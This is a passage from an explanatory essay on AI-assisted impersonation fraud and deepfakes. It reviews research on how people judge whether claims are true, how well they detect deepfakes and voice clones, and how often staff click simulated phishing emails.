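The alleged scheme also gives a rough idea of how often this approach fails. The Associated Press reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the losses of six victims, which average about $5.3 million and range from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If the other victims lost similar amounts, $129 million would mean about two dozen victims in all. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, roughly 99 in 100 targets would have lost nothing.

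That estimate could be far off, because prosecutors may have listed unusually large or small losses. It also doesn't show why the others didn't pay. Some employees presumably stayed suspicious of a confidential request from the chief executive, which would count in favour of judging messages by plausibility. Others may never have opened the email. Nobody knows how many finance clerks received an invitation like the one sent to Arup and deleted it.

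### When the order is real

Senior people fall for the same method. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A man who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then called to confirm the instruction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that the criminals had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice and puts the theft at €95 million.

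Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Its account closely matches the pattern in the American indictment, including the order in which the false chief executive and the false lawyer appear. In this case, though, the false lawyer imitated a particular person's voice, and the target was a bank chairman, who might be expected to know about fraud.

Reuters also reports that in 2025 criminals copied the voice of an Italian government minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. Ministers do not normally ring businessmen to arrange foreign transfers, so even an unusual request can succeed if the voice is convincing and the caller seems important enough.

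The fraud at Fideuram had one more step, because Molesini believed the request and told his own finance department to arrange the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. His staff were following a genuine instruction from their chairman, and if they had called him to check, he would have confirmed it. The bank soon noticed irregularities in the transfers themselves and alerted other banks and the authorities, who recovered about €53 million.

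## How do people judge whether a claim is true?

People usually judge claims without being able to check the facts themselves, as Molesini's finance staff did with their chairman's order. Brashier and Marsh (2020), in *Judging Truth*, sort decades of psychological findings into three kinds of inference. People rely on base rates, meaning how often the things they hear turn out to be true. They also rely on feelings, such as how easy a statement is to read, and on memory, tending to accept whatever matches what they already know.

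People tend to assume that a claim is true, and they believe it more readily when it is easy to process or fits what they remember. These tendencies make people more accurate on the whole, because most everyday claims are true, true statements tend to feel easier than false ones, and claims that fit with memory are more often right than claims that clash with it. Skepticism based on plausibility relies mainly on memory, although a sense that something "sounds normal" may come as much from how easy it is to process. All three tendencies lead a clerk to trust an ordinary-looking payment request, because most such requests are genuine, the clerk reads it without effort, and it resembles hundreds of others the clerk has paid.

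### Belief as the starting point

People lean towards believing unfamiliar claims, but only modestly. Brashier and Marsh give the invented example that Ghanaians have to wear their wedding clothes to court to get divorced. In Brashier and Marsh's own experiments, answers on a six-point scale averaged 0.3 points to the "true" side of the middle, and people rarely called a new claim "definitely true".

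Timothy Levine, who studies communication at the University of Oklahoma, argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people take messages as honest, without even considering that they might be lies, unless something triggers suspicion. The triggers he lists include knowing that the speaker has a motive to lie, noticing something shifty in the speaker's manner, already knowing that a statement is false, and being warned by someone else.

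A believable fake sets off few of these triggers. Its content contradicts nothing the audience knows, and a good voice clone speaks in the manner of the real person. Listeners to the Pikesville clip did not know who had made it, so they could not question the maker's motive. But everyone could see why a union leader would defend a principal, and that motive gave them a reason to doubt his defense, which was true.

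Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2021) tested how far the default extends by showing each participant one of six video clips, which included lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of one. The participants then listed their thoughts, and software searched the lists for words that expressed doubt. Only the satire prompted much doubt, and not in everyone. We would expect this result if people never inspect plausible content. But the participants had no stake in judging the clips correctly, and some may have had doubts that they didn't write down.

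When people do try to spot lies, they are bad at it. In *Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges without special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

The judges correctly identified 47% of lies but also mistook 39% of truths for lies, so the feeling that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a caller is a fraud, and then feels that the caller is lying, should raise those odds only to about 1.2 to 99.

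The same figures show why believing by default can be sensible. Suppose one message in a hundred is a lie. Someone who believes everything will be right 99 times in 100, while someone who judges each message as well as Bond and DePaulo's participants did will be right about 61 times. Levine first thought people tended to believe because of lazy thinking, but later decided the tendency was useful, because communication would not work without it and most people are honest most of the time.

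Levine writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that trust is useful where honesty is common and being duped does little harm, while suspicion is useful where deception is either common or very harmful. In a finance office that handles large transfers, most messages are honest but a lie can cost a lot of money, so the first fact favors trust and the second favors suspicion.

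Becoming suspicious does not necessarily solve the problem either. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, in 1990, even participants he had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief. The Arup employee, who suspected the first message and then paid, would fit that pattern. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel and colleagues compared people in trusting and distrustful frames of mind. The distrustful ones judged both lies and truths less accurately, partly because they relied on cues that don't actually indicate lying.

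Some knowledge of fraud seems to help people avoid it. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarises a survey by Junger and colleagues of people who had fallen for a fraud or nearly done so. Knowing about fraud had helped about half of those who escaped.

Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival to Levine's view that people don't think of lying until something triggers the thought. According to this rival, the adaptive lie detector theory, people weigh the signs they have and make an educated guess when those signs run out. Since most communication is honest, they guess "true". If this theory is right, a clerk who learns that forged requests have become common should begin to guess differently. On Levine's account, the clerk must first think of forgery when a particular request arrives. Both accounts predict that people will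 believe a fake that sounds normal if they have had no warning.

### Pictures, voices and the realism heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "realism heuristic" for a rule of thumb that people apply to pictures and sound: the more closely something resembles the real world, the more they trust it. They therefore trust a recording more than a written report of the same words. Brashier and Marsh explain this through base rates, since nearly everything people see in daily life is real.

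A photo can make a claim more believable even when it isn't evidence for the claim. Brashier and Marsh describe experiments in which Newman and colleagues showed people claims such as "The first windmills were built in Persia", half of them beside a photo. People were more likely to accept the claims with photos, although a photo of a windmill in a field doesn't show where the first one was built. In a later experiment, 90% of participants did not notice that the photos had influenced them.

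The pictures made people more likely to believe a claim only when they matched it. When the researchers put a photo of a lizard next to a statement about the mercury in thermometers, people leaned towards "false". If fakes work in a similar way, lifelike video adds more credibility to a plausible scene, such as a finance chief discussing payments, than to a bizarre one. That is a guess, because the photos in these experiments were only decoration next to trivia. People may also be slow to adjust when fakes become more common. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) did not find that changing the share of fabricated speeches significantly changed how well people told them from real ones.

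### Mercier's defence of the plausibility check

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, thinks psychologists have made people look much more gullible than they are. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if listeners had believed everything, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited them, and humans would have evolved to ignore one another. Because people instead depend on what others tell them far more than any other ape does, he reasons, they must be reasonably good at judging which messages to believe.

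Mercier calls the mechanisms people use to sort claims "open vigilance". The idea grew out of *Epistemic Vigilance*, which he wrote with Sperber, Clément and colleagues. The most basic mechanism is plausibility checking. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the backyard notices that this clashes with what he knows about elephants and backyards, and rejects the claim unless he gets a good argument for it or trusts the person who made it. Mercier considers this a strong defence because it makes it hard to talk people into beliefs that would harm them.

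Many people nevertheless say they believe very strange things. Mercier replies that they often don't act on these beliefs. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents is usually frightened and keeps quiet, whereas people who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 do so publicly, apparently without worrying that the CIA might kill them for it. Mercier calls such detached beliefs reflective. Intuitive beliefs come from seeing something or from simple testimony, and people base their behaviour on them. If Mercier's wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly.

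A request to pay a supplier is simple testimony too. So if Mercier is right about how people hold odd beliefs, an ordinary lie is more dangerous than an outlandish one to the person who believes it, because they will act on it. But Mercier accepts that reflective beliefs can do great harm to a society when many people share them.

He presents his account as a rival to the idea that people default to truth. Skeptic magazine's list of topics for its interview with him includes why Malcolm Gladwell's version of that theory, in *Talking to Strangers*, is wrong. Gladwell drew partly on Levine's work.

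Part of the disagreement is about what happens when people are tired or distracted. Mercier says they stop changing their minds. An experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, which Brashier and Marsh describe, seems to show the opposite. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as that a monishna is a star, and then saw a label saying whether each was true or false. A tone interrupted them after some of the labels. The interruptions made people remember false translations as true, but not true ones as false. Gilbert concluded that people have to accept a claim to understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. The philosophical paper *Belief* defends this view and holds that people often believe things without first considering how plausible they are.

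These results may be compatible, since people can reject Mercier's elephant using what they know about elephants, while nobody in the Hopi experiment knew anything that could contradict the translations. The video clips in Levine's study do not settle whether people check what they hear, because a person who compares a lecture with what he knows and finds no conflict will write down no doubts, just like a person who never makes the comparison. Some people did doubt the satire, so they must have compared it with something.

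The harder problem for Mercier is that people often miss errors they have the knowledge to catch. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer the question, though they know the story is about Noah. Brashier and Marsh explain that ordinary speech is full of slips, so listeners settle for a rough match with memory. Moses resembles Noah closely enough that people miss the substitution. If people check plausibility this loosely, a forger could get some details wrong and still be believed.

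Mercier also finds that human vigilance is consistently weak when several people repeat a claim they all got from one source. Listeners often fail to notice the shared source and so count one piece of evidence several times. The Arup fraud exploited the same weakness by using fake colleagues.

Mercier once gave twenty euros to a respectable-looking man who said he was a doctor at the local hospital, had lost his wallet and needed a cab to an emergency. The man offered a business card and promised that his secretary would send the money back. There was no such doctor. Nothing in the story clashed with what Mercier knew about doctors, wallets or cabs, and the sum was small enough that it was reasonable to believe him. Mercier's theory easily explains why he paid, but it gives no reason to expect vigilance to catch the next such story, except perhaps that he would remember the last one.

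Strong cognitive skills don't obviously help people judge claims that sound likely, either. In *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories*, Dolan (2024) reports an experiment by Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff in which 271 people rated invented conspiracy theories. People with stronger cognitive skills gave less credence to implausible theories, such as a government staging a terrorist attack at a train station. Skill made no significant difference for plausible theories, such as rich investors manipulating the stock market. But because the theories were fictional, it wasn't a mistake to find a stock-market plot likely, so the experiment shows only where skill affected people's ratings.

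### Why repetition makes claims sound truer

Repetition also makes claims more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 experiment, participants rated statements they had seen three times as truer than new ones. Brashier and Marsh cite a review of over 50 studies that found an effect of d = 0.39 to 0.49, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call that a medium effect.

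The usual explanation for why people believe repeated statements is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. They have some reason to, as Brashier and Marsh point out, because Argentina has one true capital and many false ones, so people hear "Buenos Aires" more often than any particular mistake. The same reasoning applies in Laplace's lottery, and it fails when many people repeat the same error, as when hundreds of accounts share the same fake clip.

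Early researchers thought that repetition affected belief only when people were unsure whether a claim was true. An experiment seemed to confirm this, since repeating statements such as "The earth is a perfect square" did not make people more likely to believe them. Lisa Fazio, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook (2019) suspected that repetition did have an effect, but one that could not show up in the answers.

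One simulation modeled 100,000 people judging statements that ranged from very implausible to very plausible. Each simulated person formed an impression of a statement that varied randomly around the statement's plausibility, and called it true if the impression passed a fixed threshold. Repetition raised every impression by the same amount, but how many people changed their answers depended heavily on the statement's plausibility. With a boost of 0.2 and a random spread of 0.5, a statement that 50 in 100 people believe at first gains about 16 more believers. A statement that 2 in 100 believe gains only about 3, because hardly anyone's impression of it is close enough to the threshold for a small boost to matter. Repetition also adds few believers to a very plausible statement, because nearly everyone already believes it.

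A graph of the gain against plausibility is therefore hump-shaped, and the position of its peak depends on which statements repetition boosts most. If repetition gives every statement the same boost, the peak lies at statements that half of people believe. The peak shifts toward more plausible statements if repetition works better on those, and toward less plausible ones if it works better on implausible statements.

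Fazio and her colleagues then ran the experiment online with 503 people and 80 statements, which ranged from ones almost nobody believes to ones almost everybody believes, with eight from each tenth of that range. Participants rated how interesting 40 of the statements were, then immediately judged all 80 as true or not true. They called 52% of the repeated statements true, against 48% of the new ones, an effect size of d = 0.41. The hump in the repetition effect peaked at statements that 53% of people believed, with a margin of error from 49% to 59%, which includes the halfway point. The results are therefore consistent with repetition giving every statement an equal boost.

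An equal boost could still exist but not show up at the extremes, so the claim about absurd statements is hard to prove. The analysis also averaged over people, so a statement that counted as implausible may have seemed likely to some participants. The change after one repetition was small, at four percentage points. In practice, repetition probably brings most new believers to fakes that are already half believable, such as a recording of a principal saying what some listeners suspected he thought.

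A forged payment request usually arrives only once, but familiarity may still make it more believable. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment in which just seeing the phrase "hen's body temperature" made people more likely to later believe a claim giving a specific temperature. If this effect extends beyond trivia, years of genuine invoices make a forged one easier to believe.

Repetition raised belief in the claim that Newton proposed the theory of relativity even among people who knew it was wrong. When participants rated how true a statement was on first seeing it, repetition no longer had a later effect, but only if they had relevant knowledge. An employee who wonders whether the chief executive is really buying a competitor usually has no such knowledge.

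In a doctoral dissertation, *Is the Plausibility Account of the Illusion of Truth Effect Plausible?*, Yoojin Chang (2019) argued that ease is only part of the explanation. Chang proposed that people quickly compare a statement with whatever is most available in memory, and that repetition works partly by making the statement itself the best match. In one of Chang's experiments, the plausibility of a statement's least plausible part predicted belief better than any measure of response speed did. If this holds for messages, one odd detail can spoil an otherwise ordinary forgery, as the mention of secrecy nearly did at Arup.

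### Honest accounts do sound more plausible

The best evidence for plausibility-based skepticism comes from research on lying. In *Plausibility*, Vrij, Deeb and colleagues (2021) reanalysed five experiments in which a total of 885 participants either described real experiences, such as a trip or a theft, or made them up. Judges rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that things had happened as described. Honest accounts scored higher in every experiment, with d between 0.71 and 1.18.

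If plausibility ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen honest account will sound more plausible than a randomly chosen lie about 69 times in 100 at the lower figure and 80 times at the higher. Plausibility is therefore a much better signal than the 54% accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's judges would suggest. But an older analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which Vrij and colleagues also report, put d at only 0.23, or about 56 times in 100. Even so, plausibility ranked eighth among the 50 signs of lying that researchers had tested most often. The five later experiments all came from Vrij's own group and used one definition of plausibility, which may be why they gave larger figures.

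Honest accounts sounded likely partly because they included more complications, such as a hotel room that was too hot because the air conditioning had failed. In one of the two experiments that counted checkable sources, such as named witnesses and receipts, truth tellers also mentioned significantly more of them. Complications, checkable sources and the amount of detail together explained, on average, about 37% of the differences in plausibility. Much of the rest probably comes from knowing what people normally do. One participant, pretending to plan a holiday, gave plenty of detail and showed a hotel reservation, but said he would fly from Tokyo to Barcelona to see the sights for less than 48 hours.

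The authors still advise investigators against using plausibility to judge honesty for now, because the ratings are subjective. They also leave open whether people wrongly mark down true accounts of rare events. Their participants were students and members of the public, who mostly had to produce a fairly long story about a topic the researchers had chosen. A forged email or a recording of under a minute contains much less to judge.

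Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, disagrees with Vrij about what plausibility is. He doesn't consider it a cue, like a pause or the number of details, because nobody can count it. It depends on the meaning of what someone says and on how much the listener knows about the situation, so it changes as the listener learns more. He still recommends judging plausibility after gathering as much background as possible, and ignoring the speaker's manner altogether. Levine puts more faith in an informed plausibility check than his theory of default belief might suggest.

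An experiment by Blair and colleagues supports him. People who had to decide whether someone with a high test score had cheated did better if they knew that the questions were very difficult. Across a series of such experiments, observers with this kind of background knowledge were right 75% of the time, and those without it 57%. Eiswert's former colleagues had such knowledge when they doubted the Pikesville recording, but most of the people who shared the recording did not.

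In a 2019 survey by Verigin and colleagues, self-described good liars said they kept their stories simple, plausible and close to the truth. Vrij and colleagues cite similar findings about criminal suspects, who avoid detail and try hard to sound plausible. Tabata and Vrij asked people in Japan how they lie and got largely the same answers as studies of other samples. All of these findings rely on self-reports, and people who think they lie well may be wrong. Simple stories could even give liars away, since honest accounts tend to be full of complications. But people don't expect complications in a message that is supposed to be short, such as a request to pay an invoice.

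## Are plausible fakes believed more often than implausible ones?

If people judge messages mainly by comparing them with what they already know, a fake that fits their expectations should fool more of them than one that doesn't. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) tested this in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* by making one politician appear to say both likely and unlikely things.

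### Three fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi

The experiment ran online in July 2022 with 601 Americans. Some watched a real video of Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat who was then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the others watched one of three deepfakes. In the plausible deepfake, she said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, which resembles things she has really said. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised the other side. A visual-effects specialist made all three from the same real footage, with the same background and tone of voice.

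Participants then wrote a few sentences about what they thought of the video. The question did not mention truth or authenticity, because asking people whether a video is real makes them suspicious of it. Coders sorted the answers by whether they accepted the video as real, doubted it, called it fake, or didn't address the matter, as with insults aimed at Pelosi.

Of the people who saw the plausible deepfake, 69.6% accepted it as real, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one. About 11% of viewers doubted the plausible clip or called it fake, compared with 39% for the implausible clips. The odds of suspicion were roughly 0.12 to 1 for the plausible clip and 0.64 to 1 for the implausible ones, an odds ratio of 5.13 with a margin of error from 3.45 to 7.63.

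The difference is large and in the direction one would expect if people check plausibility. But nearly four in ten viewers still accepted a video of a leading Democrat attacking Democrats or praising Republicans, so implausibility protected them much less than one might hope.

Among people who doubted the implausible clips, 47% said the views were not Pelosi's and 42% said the video looked artificial or manipulated. Among those who doubted the plausible clip, only 6% mentioned her views and 16% mentioned manipulation. Yet all the fakes were made from the same footage with the same process, and participants rated them as similar in quality. Viewers probably looked harder for flaws once the words had made them suspicious, or they rejected the words first and then blamed the picture.

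The most common complaint about the plausible clip, from 40% of its doubters, was that Pelosi didn't mean what she said, though they thought she had really given the speech. Some said she seemed to be reading a script. One wrote that she "looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress", and another that someone might have been holding a gun to make her do it. They may have noticed real flaws in the fake, but they explained them with something they already believed about politicians.

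People who said they cared about having accurate information were no better at telling the deepfakes from the real speech, and they were slightly less likely to call any video fake. Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly.

The experiment has several limits, including that its fakes date from 2022. Pelosi is very famous and had held consistent views for decades, so viewers had plenty to compare the speeches with. Hameleers and colleagues ask whether people would catch implausible statements as often from someone less well known. Strangers who heard the Pikesville recording, for example, knew nothing about Eiswert's views. Many viewers also agreed with the plausible message, which may have made it more welcome as well as more believable. The experiment tested nothing between the mild call for unity and the two extreme speeches, so it doesn't show how far a forger can go before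 people notice.

The same three researchers ran an earlier experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands, reported in *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes* (2024). Participants read or watched either a politician's real speech or a forged version with a radical right-wing populist message. People who doubted the forgery more often did so because the content was far from reality than because they noticed technical glitches. Even so, participants struggled to tell the deepfake from a related real video.

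A more recent result fits this pattern. Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, report that only 31% to 37% of participants recognised deepfakes that had high technical quality and a message matching the speaker's real position. Between 44% and 60% recognised deepfakes with poor quality and a message that didn't match. Because both features changed together, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the message.

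### What someone says and how they say it

Groh and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants and concluded that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said when they distinguish real political speeches from fabricated ones. Their finding seems to contradict the Pelosi result.

In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, knowing that half were fabricated. They judged some from transcripts, some from silent video, some from audio and some from video with sound. With only a transcript, they were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 64% with silent video, 81% with audio and about 86% with video and sound. The words were the same in every format, so the improvement must have come from the voice and the picture.

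Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Hameleers and colleagues measured belief, or how often people accepted a fake, while Groh and colleagues measured discernment, or how well people told fakes from real speeches. Half of the speeches in Groh and colleagues' study matched the speaker's known views, and matching was equally common among real and fake speeches (a likelihood ratio of 1). Someone who called every matching speech real and every mismatched one fake would therefore have been right about half the time.

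The 57% score on transcripts is therefore consistent with people paying close attention to the content, because the researchers had made sure that it would barely help. A forger who wants to be believed does something similar by choosing words that suit the speaker.

The mismatched speeches were also not very strange. When 84 other people rated how well each transcript fitted the politician's views, the matching and mismatched speeches differed by only about half a standard deviation. Pelosi's attack on her own party was presumably much further from what viewers expected.

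In the second experiment, which used 60 videos, results for some individual clips suggest that content still mattered when it was extreme. Participants recognised two fakes 97% of the time, more often than any others. In one, Trump announces that the United States has eradicated AIDS, and in the other he explains that deepfakes will make it easy to have him say ridiculous things. The fake that fooled the most people has him talking about his phenomenal respect for women, which many viewers could easily imagine him saying. The real video that people most often misjudged was an open-microphone recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then president of Russia. This pattern, including the mistake about the real recording, is what one would expect if people were partly judging by plausibility. But four clips can't prove much, and the two easiest fakes came from a different collection,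 which included satire.

### Can eyes and ears take over?

When a fake's content doesn't seem suspicious, people can detect it only by how it looks or sounds. The fake must have noticeable flaws, and people must be attentive to them.

People seem to notice fakes much more often when someone asks them to look. When Groh and colleagues asked directly whether videos were real, participants recognised 72% of fakes with computer-generated voices. In another experiment, 200 people saw the same fakes among real speeches, but the researchers only asked what came to mind. They expressed suspicion about 32% of the fake videos, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts. Even these rates may be too high for everyday viewing, because participants had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters about it. Few people give that much attention to a clip in a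 social media feed.

Participants also expressed suspicion about genuine items, including 6% of the videos, 9% of the audio clips and 5% of the transcripts. Unprompted suspicion was therefore about 5 times as likely for a fake video as for a genuine one, which makes it worth acting on. For audio alone, the format of the Pikesville recording, it was only about 1.5 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip.

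Convincing pictures can also make people less critical of a voice. In a further experiment, 206 people tried to tell whether a voice belonged to a politician or to an actor imitating the politician. They recognised the actor about 85% of the time when they only heard the voice, but about 75% when it accompanied genuine footage of the politician. The Arup employee saw familiar faces as well as hearing familiar voices, which would have made the voices harder to question.

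*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 56 papers on how well people detect fakes. According to Plohl and colleagues, the review covers more than 86,000 participants, who were right 55.5% of the time overall, not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images.

Such averages describe the fakes that researchers had when they ran their experiments, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Groh and colleagues' results show how quickly a score can go out of date. Participants recognised 83% of the study's improved fakes when an actor supplied the voice, but only 72% when the voice came from commercial speech software available in 2023.

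Efforts to help people detect fakes raise their scores somewhat. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found an average score of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection of fake faces, but warned against drawing strong practical conclusions from that result. Somoray, Miller and Holmes, in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed attempts to teach people to spot deepfakes and found mixed results.

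Careful thinkers also do not seem to be better at seeing or hearing that something is fake. Plohl and colleagues developed a questionnaire with 733 people in three languages and found that trust in a deepfake has two parts, trust in the content and its source and trust in the presentation, such as the voice and mouth movements. People with more media literacy, and those more inclined to stop and reflect, trusted the content less, but neither trait was related to trust in the presentation. Thinking critically may therefore help people catch odd claims without helping them hear that a voice is false.

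### Voices that pass for the real person

Voice clones are the fakes most relevant to Pikesville and the phone frauds. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 people's voices from only two recorded prompts per person. Hany Farid, a forensic specialist, had examined the Pikesville clip.

In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. The typical listener said "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the person in the other, and 11% of the time when the clips were of two different people with similar voices.

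By these numbers, Alfie Malone's check of the Pikesville clip was weak evidence against a clone. A match has a likelihood ratio of about 9 if the alternative to a genuine recording is a human with a similar voice, but only about 1.2 if the alternative is a clone.

In a second experiment, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, so a judgment that a voice was artificial had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones, so a clone might be easier to detect in a long phone call. The listeners also did not know the speakers. Somoray and colleagues report that familiarity with the person affects detection, so an employee might do better with the voice of a boss she talks to every day than with the voice of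 a finance chief on another continent.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared 40 human voices with clones of them in October 2024 and found that clones can sound as real as human voices. People judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual faces, but the researchers looked for the same effect with voices and did not find it. Listeners also rated the artificial voices as more dominant than the human voices, which might help a criminal impersonate a chief executive.

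Before the experiment, the researchers removed background noise and breaths from all the recordings, both human and cloned. Missing breaths helped specialists identify the Pikesville recording as fake, but listeners in this experiment could not use that sign. The result is therefore better evidence about the sound of the voices themselves than about a hastily made fake.

People don't always reject something when they notice it is synthetic. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 365 participants that used an educational video about viruses, with a presenter viewers did not know. Of those who saw a version with a synthetic face and voice, 54% said the video was digitally altered, compared with 32% of those who saw a version with only a synthetic voice and 14% of those who saw the real video.

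Even so, viewers rated the fully synthetic video's credibility at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for the real one. They had good reason to trust it, because the science was sound. But the flaw in the picture lowered its score by only 0.6 points when nothing in the content seemed wrong.

A lack of visible flaws is also weaker evidence that a video is real than it seems. In the same experiment, 47% of viewers of the real video said that nobody had altered it, as did 18% of viewers of the fully synthetic one. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favour of the video being real, for a fake made with 2023 tools. As fakes improve, the ratio moves towards 1. Wegmann and colleagues advise people not to take a lack of visible flaws as a sign of authenticity, and to check the source and context as well.

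### Emails that fit the job

Simulated phishing emails are a better model for a fake request to pay an invoice than speeches by famous politicians. Many organisations send these emails to their own staff to see who clicks on the link. They usually contain no synthetic media, but they show how people respond to false messages at work, when they are busy and nobody has asked them whether a message is genuine.

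Staff click on some of these emails far more than others, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a scale to explain why. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes it step by step. The scale combines the number of visible cues in an email, such as spelling mistakes, a strange sender address or threatening language, with premise alignment, which is how closely the email matches its recipients' work roles or responsibilities.

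To measure premise alignment, someone who knows the staff gives the email an even-numbered score from 0 to 8 on each of five questions:

- Does it mimic a workplace process?
- Is it relevant to the recipients' work?
- Does it fit with current events, inside or outside the organisation?
- Does it make people worry about what will happen if they don't click?
- Have the recipients had training or warnings that would help them recognise it?

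The rater adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, because training makes detection easier. A total of 18 or more is strong alignment, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak.

If a forged invoice is emailed to an accounts department at the end of the month, a rater might give it 8 for process, 8 for relevance, 4 for timing and 4 for consequences, then subtract 4 for earlier training. The total of 20 is a strong alignment. If the same email reaches a nurse, the scores for process and relevance might fall to 0 and the total to 4, and the fraud is much easier to recognise.

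The scale gives a lot of weight to alignment, meaning how well a message suits the recipient's job. It rates an email with at least 15 visible cues that it is fake as "moderately difficult" to detect if its alignment is strong, the same rating it gives an email with few cues and weak alignment.

The measure is still rough. It relies on the rater's judgement, and a rater who already knows how many people clicked could easily adjust the scores to fit. An email that mimics a business process gets an extra cue, which should make it easier to detect, but it also scores higher for alignment, which should make it harder. Premise alignment is also not quite the same as plausibility, since it includes fear of consequences and past training.

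### The vacation policy and the password

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, shows how much the choice of message can matter. The study analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California, sent to 19,789 employees between January and October 2023. Each employee received one a month for eight months, and the researchers counted a click on the link as a failure.

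| What the email was supposedly about | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account, reset needed | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Stolen password, reset needed | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| Shared medical file | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Document to review in DocuSign | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| New building evacuation plan | 17,359 | 10.3% |
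| Speeding ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| New dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| New vacation and sick-time policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* contrasts the Outlook notice with the vacation policy notice. In the study, employees were about 17 times as likely to click on the vacation notice as on the Outlook notice.

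Like the vacation notice, the password notice was plausible, because IT departments do sometimes ask people to reset their passwords. But a threatening message about an account is probably the best-known kind of phishing email, so people recognise it as a typical fraud. A new vacation policy wouldn't remind most people of fraud. Their doubt about the password notice comes from knowing how criminals behave, which is closer to Hume's reason for ignoring marriage rumours than to his reason for rejecting miracles.

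Plausibility alone doesn't easily explain other results in the table. A notice about enrolling for benefits is as ordinary as one about vacation, but only a quarter as many people clicked on it. The timing may have been wrong, since American employers often run enrolment in the autumn. Twice as many people clicked on the speeding ticket as on the DocuSign request, although a traffic authority has less reason to write to a hospital employee's work address than a colleague does. People may have been worried about a fine, or curious. Nobody rated the ten emails for plausibility or premise alignment, so we can't separate these explanations using this study.

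Clicking on an email also doesn't show that someone believed it. Some people may have clicked to find out whether it was genuine, and some who didn't click may never have opened it. Reading about a vacation policy seems harmless, so people may have clicked without thinking much about whether the message was true, though they might be more careful about sending money.

The study suggests that clicks depended more on the message than on a few gullible employees. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Resisting one email did not strongly predict whether someone would resist the next.

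Four out of five employees saw training material if they clicked, while the rest saw only an error page. The training made the biggest relative difference for the email about a stolen password, which 3.4% of the untrained group clicked on, compared with about 1.1% of the trained groups. It made essentially no difference for the vacation notice, which 31% of the untrained group clicked on, compared with 30% to 32% in each of the four trained groups.

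## Why does the plausibility check fail when the faker chooses the content?

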